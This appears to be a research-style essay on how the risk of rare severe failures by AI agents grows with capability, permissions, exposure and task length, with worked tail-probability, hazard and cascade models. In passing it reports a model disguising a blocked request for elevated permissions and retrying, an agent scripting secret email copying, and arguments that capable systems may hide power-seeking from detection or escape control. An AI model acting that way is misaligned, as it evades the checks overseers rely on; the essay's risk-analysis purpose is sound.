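# How the risk of rare catastrophes grows as AI agents can do more, and how to estimate it from small failures

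## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out a series of actions through tools such as a web browser or a command line. Current agents combine a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with software that turns the model's text into actions. As the models improve, agents make fewer mistakes on ordinary work, and people give them more of it, often with passwords, budgets and less supervision. The remaining mistakes can then do more damage than earlier ones did. The first question is whether the danger of severe accidents grows faster than the ability of agents. The second is how to estimate that danger before the severe accidents have happened. Nuclear engineers and insurers faced the second question long before AI agents existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

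### Two imaginary agents

Suppose a company uses two agents. The drafting agent writes emails, and an employee reads each one before sending it. The acting agent writes emails and can also send them, run code on the company's servers and pay invoices. A *run* is one attempt at one task from start to finish, and each agent makes 10,000 runs a year.

The drafting agent gets something wrong in 5% of its runs, which comes to 500 mistakes a year. Of these, 490 cost $20 each in an employee's time, and the reader misses the other 10, which cost $1,000 each. The acting agent has a better model and gets something wrong in only 1% of its runs, so each year it makes about 90 mistakes that cost $20 and just under 10 that cost $1,000. But its worst case is much worse, because in one run out of 50,000 it does $1 million of damage, for example by deleting the customer database together with its backup.

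The two differ first in their *action space*, the set of actions an agent can take and has permission for, including those it can reach only by combining others. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, makes the same distinction between drafting a message and sending it, and sorts 177,436 public agent tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something outside the agent. The last group grew from 27% of usage in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimates usage from downloads, so the figures track what people install better than what agents do with it. Combinations matter because an agent that can read files and send email can leak a customer list, even if nobody gave it a tool for that. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) also locates the risk in combinations, since developers can easily spot and exclude single actions that are harmful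 in themselves.

The *action distribution* is how likely the agent is to take each possible action, given its tasks and circumstances. It can differ widely between two agents with identical permissions. A *distribution shift* is a change in tasks, tools, permissions or the model that makes past data unrepresentative of future behaviour. If the company lets the drafting agent send what it writes, years of drafting records become a poor guide to its behaviour, even though the model is the same. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy built from 695 documented incidents, treats this kind of permission as separate from capability and examines how the same failure changes as people delegate more. In practice, permission and capability tend to increase together, because people delegate more to agents that work well.

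*Exposure* is the amount of activity in which a failure could occur, counted in runs, actions or hours. *Severity* is the size of the harm on a stated scale, which here is dollars. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) instead rates failures by the scope of possible harm, its reversibility, the agent's autonomy at the time and the chance of detecting the problem before harm occurs, and describes these ratings as illustrative judgements. The last two criteria concern the probability that someone will catch the failure. A rating that combines them with the size of the harm cannot be used to work out how probability falls as size grows.

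*Tail risk* is the probability of outcomes above a high severity threshold, together with the harm they would do. It differs from the worst case in the strict sense, which doesn't depend on probability. Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment* defines a worst-case accident as the most harmful one physically possible, however unlikely, and uses a separate term for the worst accident that people find credible.

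A *barrier* is anything that can stop a failure from becoming harm, such as a permission limit, a monitor or a person who refuses. The employee who reads the drafts is one. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), in which the AI developer assessed its own model Claude Mythos Preview, starts from the point that a harmful action must be attempted and must then succeed:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

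Barriers affect the second factor, which a more capable agent may raise even while the first factor falls. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model reports that a blocking mode in the company's coding tool stopped an early version of the model from starting a process with elevated permissions. The agent disguised the request and tried again, and the tool blocked that too. Both blocks came from one system, so a single flaw in it could have let both attempts through. Such a flaw would be a *common cause*, meaning one fault or circumstance that makes several barriers, or several agents, fail together. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring agents, says that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, which is a reason to expect common causes among agents.

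A *near miss* is an event that could have led to severe harm if a barrier or chance had not stopped, reversed or limited it. According to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026 that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts and nobody lost anything, but the event still provides some information about agents that handle email. How much it provides depends on how likely the agent was to run them.

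### How quickly large losses become rare

Let S be the severity of one run, with S = 0 when nothing goes wrong. The *exceedance probability*, P(S > s), is the chance that a run costs more than s. The error rate is this probability at s = $0, which is 5% for the drafting agent and 1% for the acting agent. At $20 the probability is 0.1% for both. At $1,000 it is zero for the drafting agent and 0.002% for the acting agent, so which agent looks worse depends on the threshold.

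Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, built the curve from a list of scenarios, each with a probability and a consequence. They ordered the scenarios by damage and added up the probabilities, starting from the most damaging. They called the smoothed result the risk curve.

The shape of its right-hand end, or tail, matters a great deal. In a thin tail, probability falls at least as fast as an exponential curve, so each equal increase in the loss divides the probability by the same factor or a larger one. In a *heavy tail*, probability falls more slowly than that. A common example is the power law, where each doubling of the loss divides the probability by the same factor. The table compares a thin tail with a heavy one, using probabilities among failures only and two curves set to agree at $1,000.

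| Loss greater than | Thin tail, 10^(−s), s in thousands of dollars | Heavy tail, 0.1/s² |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| $2,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 40 |
| $5,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 250 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 10^100 | 1 in 100,000 |

A hundred recorded failures would include, on average, one loss above $2,000 under the thin tail and two or three under the heavy one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A $100,000 loss will never happen under the thin tail, but under the heavy one it is a problem for anyone with enough exposure.

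### Three things "risk" can mean

Kaplan and Garrick objected to defining risk as probability times consequence, because the product equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They defined risk as the whole curve of probability against consequence. People who set budgets or safety limits still want a single number, and at least three are in use. Paté-Cornell's 2025 paper for the Hoover Institution notes that risk can mean the probability of failure in a given time. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives the expected value as an often-used definition. The third number, which matters to insurers and banks, is the size of the loss to prepare for.

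If a period has n independent runs, each with probability p of catastrophe, the first number, the probability of at least one catastrophe, is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The second, the expected harm, is n times the average loss per run. The third, the worst loss to expect in the period, is the largest loss that at least one of the n runs will reach on average. It corresponds to value-at-risk in finance, a threshold that losses exceed only with a small chosen probability, here 1/n per run.

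| Case | Chance of a loss of $1 million or more in a year | Expected harm in a year | Worst loss to expect in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting agent, 10,000 runs | 0 | $19,800 | $1,000 |
| Acting agent, 10,000 runs | 18% | $211,600 | $1,000 |
| Acting agent, 100,000 runs | 86% | $2,116,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Acting agent, 10,000 runs, rare loss now $10 million | 18% | $2,011,600 | $1,000 |

At 10,000 runs, the two agents are equally risky by the third measure. Increasing exposure tenfold multiplies the acting agent's chance of catastrophe by about five, its expected harm by ten, and its worst expected loss by a thousand. Making the rare loss ten times larger changes only the expected harm. A statement that "the risk doubled" is therefore unclear unless the reader knows which measure it refers to.

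*Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (2025) pairs value-at-risk with the average of the losses beyond that threshold. Value-at-risk does not measure how large those losses are, and the average partly corrects this. For the acting agent at 10,000 runs, the average over the worst ten-thousandth of runs is about $200,000, and it rises to about $2 million when the rare loss grows tenfold.

Common causes can lower the first measure without changing the expected harm. If the million-dollar failures arrived ten at a time, with the same average number per year, the chance of a year with any of them would drop from 18% to about 2%, but each batch would cost $10 million.

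### The argument in premises

The claim that severe risk outgrows capability rests on a short chain of reasoning:

1. In each run, an agent in effect samples from an action distribution.
2. More capability and more permission shift that distribution.
3. The severe actions lie in its tail.
4. Small shifts in a distribution change its tail disproportionately.
5. Therefore severe risk does not rise in step with capability.

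Premise 1 is close to a plain description of how language models work. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* defines an agent as a function from an input to a probability distribution over traces and outputs. A trace is the record of what the agent did on the way. The loss depends on the trace, so an agent can complete its task correctly and still do harm. *Forecasting Rare LLM Behaviors* (2025) reports that seemingly ineffective jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) produce harmful answers when repeated often enough. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* points out that with billions of queries a day, even rare worst-case behaviour will occur.

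The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* raises a serious objection to picturing this as a lottery. It argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for a system to take at random, and that the danger lies in systems that sometimes choose them deliberately. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a related result: under its conditions, an agent that pursues a fixed and slightly wrong objective is safe while its behaviour is simple or random, and catastrophe comes from extraordinary competence. Neither point covers every severe loss, since deleting a database can take one command, and Stein cites agents in commercial use that have done it. But the objection seems right for any loss that requires a plan. The probability of such a loss would be concentrated in the few situations that trigger the plan, and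 *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) also describes tail risks this way.

A statement from a developer supports premise 2. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far, meaning that its behaviour best matched the company's intentions, and that it likely posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. Anthropic compared it to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up harder and more remote climbs. The model could do more harm when it went wrong, its methods were harder for an ordinary user to follow, and people were tempted to watch it less because it was reliable.

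This is a company's judgement of its own product and is not based on a severity curve. The company put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models", and all of the severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model. Newer releases are not always better aligned. In June, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 slightly behind the older Mythos Preview on alignment. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, states that "autonomy raises failure severity", but calls this rule qualitative rather than an empirical measurement.

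Premise 3 holds partly by selection, since few people would keep using an agent that did severe harm every week. Premise 4 is a claim about probability that we can test by calculation, and whether it holds depends on the shape of the tail and the kind of shift. The conclusion is also incomplete, because "in step with capability" doesn't specify a scale for capability. The same growth in risk can look steep when plotted against a test score that rises slowly, but gradual when plotted against a task length that doubles every few months.

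Trout and colleagues come closest to measuring a trend. From 2023 to 2025, their index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year while their index of usage grew by about 350% a year. Over the two years, incidents rose about fourfold and usage about twentyfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. The largest losses seem to have grown over a similar period, from a refund policy that an airline's chatbot invented in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths and lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues call the incident data too noisy for strong conclusions, and the lead author works for a company that insures AI. Most of these cases also concern what a system said, not what it did. With twenty times the usage, the worst case on record would tend to get worse even if the severity distribution had not changed.

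### What small failures can tell

The second question is what we can learn from frequent, recoverable failures about severe ones that have not happened. The acting agent averages about a hundred small failures a year and one large one every five years. After two years without a large failure, the company would have data on about two hundred small failures and no large ones.

Whether those data help depends on what connects the small failures to the large ones. If a wrong payment of $1,000 and a wrong payment of $1 million come from the same misreading of an invoice, counting the smaller errors helps estimate the risk of the larger one. If the large loss comes from a plan that only an unusual situation triggers, the small errors may be no help in estimating it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) states more generally that when a model's scores on common inputs carry little information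 about its scores on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only the common inputs can predict the rare scores. The paper also treats the shape of the tail as a property of the model that training can change, so developers might be able to build agents whose small failures help predict large ones.

Anthropic encountered this problem in practice. It had difficulty imitating long sessions on networked computers in its automated tests. Mythos Preview's reckless actions occurred in such sessions, and the company did not know the level of risk when it first used the early versions internally.

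A falling number of small failures is also ambiguous. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that a more capable system may better predict which attempts to gain power people would detect, and may limit itself to those they would miss. Fewer warning incidents would then mean that the risk had become harder to see. Kaplan and Garrick dealt with unseen dangers by adding a category to the list of scenarios for everything nobody had thought of, and asking what probability it deserved. They noted that one piece of evidence about this category is always available, which is that nothing in it has happened yet.

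## The argument that severe risk grows faster than ability, tested on simple models

Capability has no natural unit, so how steeply risk rises with it depends on the scale chosen. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives guesses of the risk from future AI systems run by a company that makes no special effort against hidden misbehaviour. Systems that make AI research three times faster are guessed to be about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The guess is 5% for systems that make research ten times faster, and 25% for systems that fully automate it. Between the first two guesses, the risk grows by a factor of 20 while the research speed-up grows by a factor of 3.3. But if we measured capability by the speed-up raised to the power 2.5, the risk would be roughly proportional to capability.

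Two other questions avoid the problem because they compare quantities that have units. The first is whether severe risk grows faster than exposure, which would make an average run more dangerous. The second is whether the frequency of severe failures grows faster than that of small ones. A company with good enough records could answer both without defining capability.

### Exposure, probability and severity

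For a period of use, the expected harm is a product:

expected harm = exposure × probability of a harmful action × mean severity

Here exposure is the number of runs, the probability is per run, and mean severity is averaged over only the runs that cause harm. The Redwood post gives three reasons for risk to rise with capability. More capable systems may be more likely to work against their developers, people will use them more and give them more access, and the systems will be better at causing damage once they try. These reasons match the three factors only roughly, because more access also raises severity.

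Suppose a company replaces its agent with a more capable one and gives it ten times as many runs. The new agent takes harmful actions one fifth as often per run, but it has wider permissions, and its average harmful action does four times as much damage. Expected harm per run falls by 20% (1/5 × 4 = 0.8), but total expected harm rises eightfold (10 × 0.8 = 8).

If exposure grows by a factor E, severity grows by a factor S, and the probability falls by a factor D, total harm rises when E × S is greater than D. In the example, the probability would have to fall fortyfold to keep total harm constant. Harm grows faster than exposure only when S is greater than D. In the example S is 4 and D is 5, so the company's total harm rose but its harm per unit of exposure fell. People who argue about whether agents are "getting safer" may be using different measures. In the incident index of Trout and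 colleagues, incidents per unit of use fell about fivefold in two years, so harm per unit of use rose only if the average incident became more than five times as severe.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), of the US Federal Reserve, split the product more finely in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They adapted the formula banks use for expected losses on loans. For one episode, such as a customer session, they multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its *blast radius*, meaning the records, accounts, systems or dollars it can reach. This result must still be multiplied by exposure. In their main simulation, human review alone lets through an irreversible catastrophic action in about 0.066% of sessions, or about 660 in a year with a million sessions.

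Their severity term has a part for recovery:

severity = magnitude × (1 − recoverable share)

The recoverable share is the chance that someone detects the harm in time, multiplied by the chance that they can then repair it. Severity can therefore rise if people become slower to notice harm, even when the agent's actions stay the same. In the simulation, an attack on the agent lowers the recoverable share from 85% to 25%, so the remaining damage rises fivefold, from 15% to 75%.

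The same attack also makes harmful actions more likely and widens their reach, so multiplying the factors' separate averages underestimates the expected loss. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 sessions of 12 steps each, with an attack in 3% of them. Multiplying the averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true average was $1,775. Of the worst 1% of sessions, 98% involved an attack. Bankers call this tendency of factors to get worse together *wrong-way risk*.

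Nagaraj and Lee chose these numbers for illustration rather than taking them from a deployment, but the error is easy to make. The simple product at the start is exact only because its severity is averaged over the runs that did harm. A company that measured the probability in all its runs but the severity in calm tests would underestimate its losses in the same way.

### Small failures, large failures and the shape of the tail

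Expected harm combines small and large losses, so we cannot use it to tell which is growing faster. For that we need the exceedance probability at several thresholds. The case for alarm assumes that a small shift in a distribution changes its tail disproportionately, an assumption that holds best for the normal distribution (the bell curve).

The table uses a severity scale on which the original distribution has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It compares the effect of raising the mean by one standard deviation with that of widening the spread by a quarter while keeping the mean the same.

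| Severity above | Original probability | Mean raised by 1 | Spread widened by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.5 (3 times) | 0.212 (1.3 times) |
| 2 | 0.0228 | 0.159 (7 times) | 0.0548 (2.4 times) |
| 4 | 0.0000317 | 0.00135 (43 times) | 0.000687 (22 times) |
| 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 3.5 million (290 times) | 1 in 1.3 million (800 times) |

The multiplier grows with the threshold because the bell curve falls more and more steeply. When the mean rises by d, the height of the curve at severity s changes by a factor of e^(ds − d²/2), which increases exponentially with s. A wider spread has an even stronger effect at high enough severities. It is also harder to notice, since the average does not move and severities above 1 become only a third more common. A developer could therefore make an agent more variable and see little change in the everyday failure rate.

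Losses in dollars cannot follow a bell curve, because the curve extends below zero, but their logarithms can. If 0 on the scale stands for a loss of $100 and each unit stands for a tenfold increase, then 1 is $1,000, 4 is $1 million and 6 is $100 million. Raising the mean by 1 makes every loss ten times larger, which is no longer a small shift. Losses above $1,000 become three times as common, and losses above $1 million become 43 times as common.

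Under a power law, by contrast, doubling every loss makes small and large losses more common by the same factor. Suppose the chance that a failure costs more than s thousand dollars is 0.1/s², and every loss then doubles. The chance of exceeding s becomes the old chance of exceeding s/2, which is 0.4/s². Losses above $1,000 and losses above $100,000 both become four times as common, so there are still 10,000 losses above $1,000 for each one above $100,000.

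The same holds for any Pareto tail, which is a power law that starts at some minimum loss s₀:

P(S > s) = (s₀/s)^a

Multiplying every loss by c multiplies this probability by c^a at all thresholds above the new minimum, so severe failures become more common by the same factor as small ones. Adding a fixed amount to every loss increases the frequency of small failures more than that of severe ones, which is the opposite of what the argument assumes. If each failure costs an extra $1,000, losses above $2,000 become four times as common, while losses above $100,000 become only 2% more common.

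The exponent a would have to change. If it fell from 2 to 1.5 while losses above $1,000 stayed as common as before, losses above $100,000 would become ten times as common. Only loss data, not a model, can show whether an agent's exponent changes when people give it more access.

So the assumption about tails is true of only some distributions, and knowing that a distribution has a heavy tail isn't enough to tell whether it holds. The lognormal distribution in the dollar example above is heavy-tailed, but its severe losses grow faster than its small ones.

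A large multiplier also doesn't necessarily mean a large danger. If the chance of a severe loss is one in a billion per run, multiplying it by 290 gives about one in 3.5 million, which most companies could ignore at 10,000 runs a year. Under the power law, the probability of severe losses grows only as fast as that of small ones, but it starts much higher than one in a billion.

### Longer tasks

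People often describe growing autonomy as a growing number of steps before anyone checks the work. The *hazard* is the chance of a failure in the next step, given that none has happened so far. If the hazard is a constant h, the chance of at least one failure in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. When h is small this is very close to

P(at least one failure in T steps) = 1 − exp(−hT)

If the chance of failure at each step is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one failure is 9.5% in a run of 100 steps, 18% in 200, 63% in 1,000 and 86% in 2,000. Doubling the length of a run less than doubles the chance of failure. If each half of the doubled run has a chance p of failure, the chance that at least one half fails is 2p − p², which is less than 2p.

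Nagaraj and Lee use the same formula for the probability of a harmful action but state that doubling T raises it "super-linearly at small h". The formula doesn't support this. With the ordinary hazard from their simulation, 0.004 per step, the probability is 4.7% for a 12-step session and 9.2% for a 24-step session, which is 1.95 times as much. A smaller hazard brings the factor closer to 2 but never above it. The expected number of harmful actions, hT, exactly doubles when T doubles.

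The claim could hold if the hazard rose during a run. The Weibull formula, a common model for this, replaces hT with (T/c)^k, where c sets the time scale. The hazard is constant when k = 1, falls during the run when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. When the chance of failure is small, doubling T multiplies that chance by about 2^k, which is 1.5 for k = 0.6 and 4 for k = 2. Even with a constant hazard, expected harm can grow faster than run length if later mistakes do more damage. If a mistake ruins all the work already done, and the damage is proportional to that work, expected harm grows with T², so doubling the run quadruples it.

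Researchers' evidence about k comes from failures to complete tasks. METR, a research organisation, tests AI agents on tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant hazard fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more parameter. An agent would then have a half-life. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord suggested that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one means failing the whole task, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

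In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that put k significantly below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6. If k is 0.6, doubling the length of a short task would raise its small chance of failure by only about half.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that these curves cannot show whether the hazard rises or falls during a task, because they average over different tasks. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate of 2 per hour on half the tasks in a test and 0.1 per hour on the other half. Almost all its successes on long tasks will be of the easier kind. A single curve fitted to all the results would therefore show the failure rate falling from about 1 per hour towards 0.1, even though the rate is constant within each kind of task.

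Zhao's solution is to look at repeated runs of the same task. The chance that two runs both succeed reflects twice the accumulated hazard of one run. If the hazard is constant, a single run would need a task twice as long to have that same chance of success. If the hazard rises during a task, less than twice as long is enough, since the extra time is more dangerous than the time before it. In general, the task has to be 2^(1/k) times as long.

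Zhao applied this to two releases of METR's data. In the earlier release, all five of the strongest models had 95% intervals that indicated a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times. In the later release, three of the five models that allowed this comparison also had such intervals. But when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually timed, none of the ten strongest models in the later release showed a clear rise. No model showed a clear fall in any of the main analyses.

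The result assumes that repeated runs are independent, that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, and that a long task behaves like a short one that continues. These assumptions cannot be tested with the data. If the last one is false, k above 1 may only mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people.

One experiment does show a hazard that rises within a single run. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) varied the number of errors in a model's earlier turns and measured its accuracy at turn 100. More errors in the history led to more new errors, including in larger models. But Qwen3 models that reason before they answer stayed equally accurate whatever the history.

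None of this measures harm, since an agent that fails at its task may simply stop. Nagaraj and Lee's claim could be right about some agents, but only if the hazard of harmful actions rises, and even the evidence that the hazard of ordinary failure rises holds only under certain conditions.

### Actions that need several things at once

Some severe actions are impossible until the agent has every skill and permission they require. An agent that can reach a database but not its backup cannot destroy both, however many times it runs. Once someone gives it access to the backup, the chance rises above zero. The rate of small failures may not change when this happens, so it can't be relied on to reveal the new risk.

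Skills usually improve gradually, whereas permissions are granted all at once. If a harmful plan has 20 steps and every step must succeed, an agent that is 80% reliable per step completes the plan 1.2% of the time. At 90% reliability it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. Halving the error rate from 20% to 10% therefore makes the agent better at its ordinary work and also makes the harmful plan ten times as likely to succeed if the agent attempts it. Improvements beyond 99% add little because the chance of success is already high and cannot exceed 100%. The calculation assumes that the agent gets one attempt at each step. If it could notice a failed step and retry it, the sharp rise in the plan's chance of success would come at a lower reliability per attempt.

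The number of combinations also grows faster than the number of tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and 20 tools form 190. These counts are only an upper limit on the opportunities for harm, since most pairs are harmless and the agent has no reason to try many of the harmful ones.

The Redwood Research post relies on a series of such requirements. An AI system that wanted to take control would need to sabotage work or escape its developer's control, and after escaping it would still have to outcompete humans. Each of these takes a lot of ability, so the author expects systems that deceive their developers to become plausible well before most of the risk arrives, and the risk to then rise quickly. This is a reasoned guess, and the author calls the numbers very uncertain.

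Withholding permissions is the simplest protection, but it may not last. Anthropic wrote that it could not rely on missing permissions alone to rule out any of the harmful pathways it examined for Claude Mythos Preview, because the model already had the opportunity to take most of the actions involved. The company therefore had to base its case for low risk on the model's behaviour and on monitoring and security.

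Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, builds a mathematical model of a threshold. A parameter α varies at random. It might represent computing resources, the system's autonomy or the strength of an attack. Below a critical value α_c, the system stays in a safe state and the loss is zero. Above α_c, the safe state disappears, the system jumps to a distant state, and the loss increases with the size of the jump.

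Perrier's theorem assumes that a loss exceeds a large value y exactly when α exceeds α_c by at least some margin η(y), and that this margin shrinks to zero as y grows. The chance of a very large loss is then almost the same as the chance that α exceeds α_c. Under these assumptions, keeping α below α_c would prevent all very large losses.

The margin can shrink only if the largest losses occur just past the threshold. In Perrier's main example, a fold, the distance of the new state grows with the square root of α − α_c, so larger losses occur further past the threshold and the margin grows with y. The distance starts from zero, so there is no jump at the threshold.

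Perrier concludes that the losses have a tail close to a Pareto. In the fold, however, the tail of the losses depends on the tail of α. If α is normally distributed and the loss is the squared distance (one of Perrier's examples), the losses have a thin tail. A Pareto tail would need a power law in α itself, so a threshold alone doesn't produce heavy-tailed losses.

A simpler version of the model assumes that crossing α_c always causes a loss of at least $1 million, and that no value of α below α_c can cause one. The chance of such a loss is then the chance of crossing α_c. If α is normally distributed and the threshold is four standard deviations above its mean, raising the mean by one standard deviation multiplies that chance by 43, as in the earlier table. Nobody could use this to monitor a real agent yet, because Perrier has no data and does not specify what α would be.

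### Failures that happen together

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more copies fail on the same day is about 1 in 9 million. If one shared fault causes all the failures, that chance is 1 in 1,000, and all 1,000 copies fail together. Both cases average one failure a day, so even a long record of the average would not distinguish them.

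Even a shared fault that accounts for 1% of each copy's chance of failing raises the chance of ten or more copies failing together to about one in 100,000, roughly 90 times what it would be if the copies failed independently.

If the company doubles the number of independent copies to 2,000, the average number of failures doubles, but the chance of ten or more in a day rises about 400-fold, from almost nothing to one in 22,000. That chance grows much faster than exposure. With a fully shared fault, the chance stays at one in 1,000, but twice as many copies fail. Expected harm is then proportional to exposure, unless a larger event also does more harm per copy, for example because the staff cannot repair 2,000 failures at once.

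Nagaraj and Lee simulated the intermediate case, in which agents share a model but also have faults of their own. They calculated how large a reserve each agent would need to cover recoverable losses in all but the worst 1% of cases. A single agent needed $2,245. In a fleet of 256, each agent needed $153 if the agents were independent, because good and bad luck partly cancelled out, but $782 if they shared a model. The dollar amounts are invented, but in general a shared fault sets a minimum reserve per agent that enlarging the fleet does not lower.

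Agents can also fail together because one failure causes the next. An agent may write a wrong value into a file that other agents read, or pass on an instruction that an attacker planted. Let R be the average number of further failures that each failure causes. The average total, counting the original failure, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R), for R below 1

The average size of a cascade is 2 when R = 0.5, 10 when R = 0.9 and 100 when R = 0.99. If R is proportional to the number of other agents that each agent can affect, doubling that number can raise R from 0.45 to 0.9, which multiplies the average size by 5.5.

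As R rises, the chance of a large cascade grows faster than the average cascade size. If the number of direct follow-on failures follows a Poisson distribution with mean R, the usual model for counts of independent events, the chance that one failure grows into ten or more is 1.4% when R = 0.5 and about 19% when R = 0.9. Over the same range, the share of failures that stay isolated falls from 61% to 41%. Cascades therefore show the difference between small and large failures more clearly than most of the models above, because severe events become much more common while the number of original mistakes stays the same.

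At R = 1 the formula breaks down, and above it a single failure can spread through a fixed share of the fleet, however large the fleet is. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, a compromised agent infects 0.8 others on average through shared credentials and tools, and persuades another 0.4 by sending them messages. An outbreak through either channel alone would die out, but together they give R = 1.2. In their model, a large outbreak reaches a share S of the fleet, where S = 1 − e^(−RS), or about 31% for R = 1.2. Adding the two numbers assumes that an agent that acted on a persuasive message can then infect others through the technical channel as well. If it can only forward the message, R is the larger of the two numbers, 0.8, and the outbreak dies out.

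Cascades and common causes can also combine. Nagaraj and Lee consider agents that imitate each other, so that each agent's loss rises by a fraction λ of the average loss among the others. This multiplies both the fleet's average loss and the effect of any shared fault by 1/(1 − λ), which is 2 when λ = 0.5. If nothing is shared and λ is constant, a large fleet loses more on average but still has no unusually bad days. But if agents imitate each other more when conditions are bad, the whole fleet can have a bad day even if every agent runs on a different model, so buying agents from several developers would not by itself protect a company. Nagaraj and Lee call it a conjecture that imitation increases in bad conditions, and they know of no experiment that has tested it.

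## What happens to agents' actions when they get more tools, time and freedom

Each of these models calculates the consequences of an assumed shift in what agents do. Whether agents' actions shift when people give them more tools, time and freedom is an empirical question, and most of the data from 2025 and 2026 cover one factor at a time.

### More tools that act

Stein collected 177,436 agent tools from public servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. Of 73,338 candidate servers, 19,388 were real and had clearly described tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, labelled each tool as reading, analysing or changing something. Fourteen people each labelled 100 tools and agreed with the model on 81% of them.

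Tools that change something had risen to 65% of downloads by February 2026, though they make up only 36% of published tools. Stein attributes the rise to general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. General-purpose tools make up 14% of published tools and 45% of downloads, but these labels are rough, since experts agreed with the model on only 72% of servers. A single tool for controlling a browser or computer can add more to what an agent can do than dozens of narrow tools, because it allows almost anything a person could do at the same screen.

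Only about a fifth of the servers have download figures, and Stein warns that these may mostly reflect developers trying things out. The study is therefore good evidence that the range of actions available to agents is growing, but weak evidence about which actions they take.

Stein's measure of stakes has a similar limit. It comes from a survey of American workers about how much their decisions affect other people and their employer, and each tool gets the score of the occupation it supports. By this measure, most tools that take actions are medium-stakes, though tools for financial transactions are spreading quickly. But the score describes a typical job, so it is a weak guide to the largest loss the tool could cause.

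Agents also help build these tools. The share of new servers with visible signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. If this continues, the number of programmers will no longer limit how fast action spaces grow.

### Why the number of tool sequences is not a measure of risk

An agent with n tools that takes L steps can use them in n^L different sequences. Ten tools and 20 steps give 10^20 sequences, and 20 tools give about a million times as many. It is tempting to conclude that the danger has also grown a million times, or at least enormously. But the probabilities of all the sequences add up to 1 however many there are. What matters is how the agent spreads that probability over them:

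expected harm per run = sum over all sequences of P(sequence) × harm(sequence)

Adding tools can multiply the number of damaging action sequences and still make damage less likely. Suppose an agent picks at random from ten tools, one of which does damage whenever it is used. The chance of damage in 20 steps is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Adding ten harmless tools multiplies the number of damaging sequences by about 770,000, but the chance of damage falls to 64% because the agent picks the bad tool half as often. Real agents reuse a small number of familiar sequences and never try most of the others, so the number of damaging sequences is an even worse guide to their risk.

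The count also depends on how a developer divides actions into tools. A command line is a single tool, so an agent with only a command line has one possible sequence of each length, although it can do nearly anything the computer can do. Replacing the command line with 50 narrow, well-guarded tools would greatly increase the count but probably make the agent safer. Stein makes the general point that a large action space is not itself a harm. The number n^L is useful for showing that nobody can test every sequence, which is why later methods in this field rely on sampling.

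### Longer turns and less approval

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has some of the best data on how much freedom people give agents. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) from software customers built on Anthropic's models. Privacy rules kept them from reading the calls, so they had Claude, the company's own model, rate each one for risk and autonomy and judge how closely people supervised it.

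About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. This figure may be too low, because Anthropic cannot see the safeguards that customers run on their own systems. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls. That is an upper limit, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none but almost never missed it. Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

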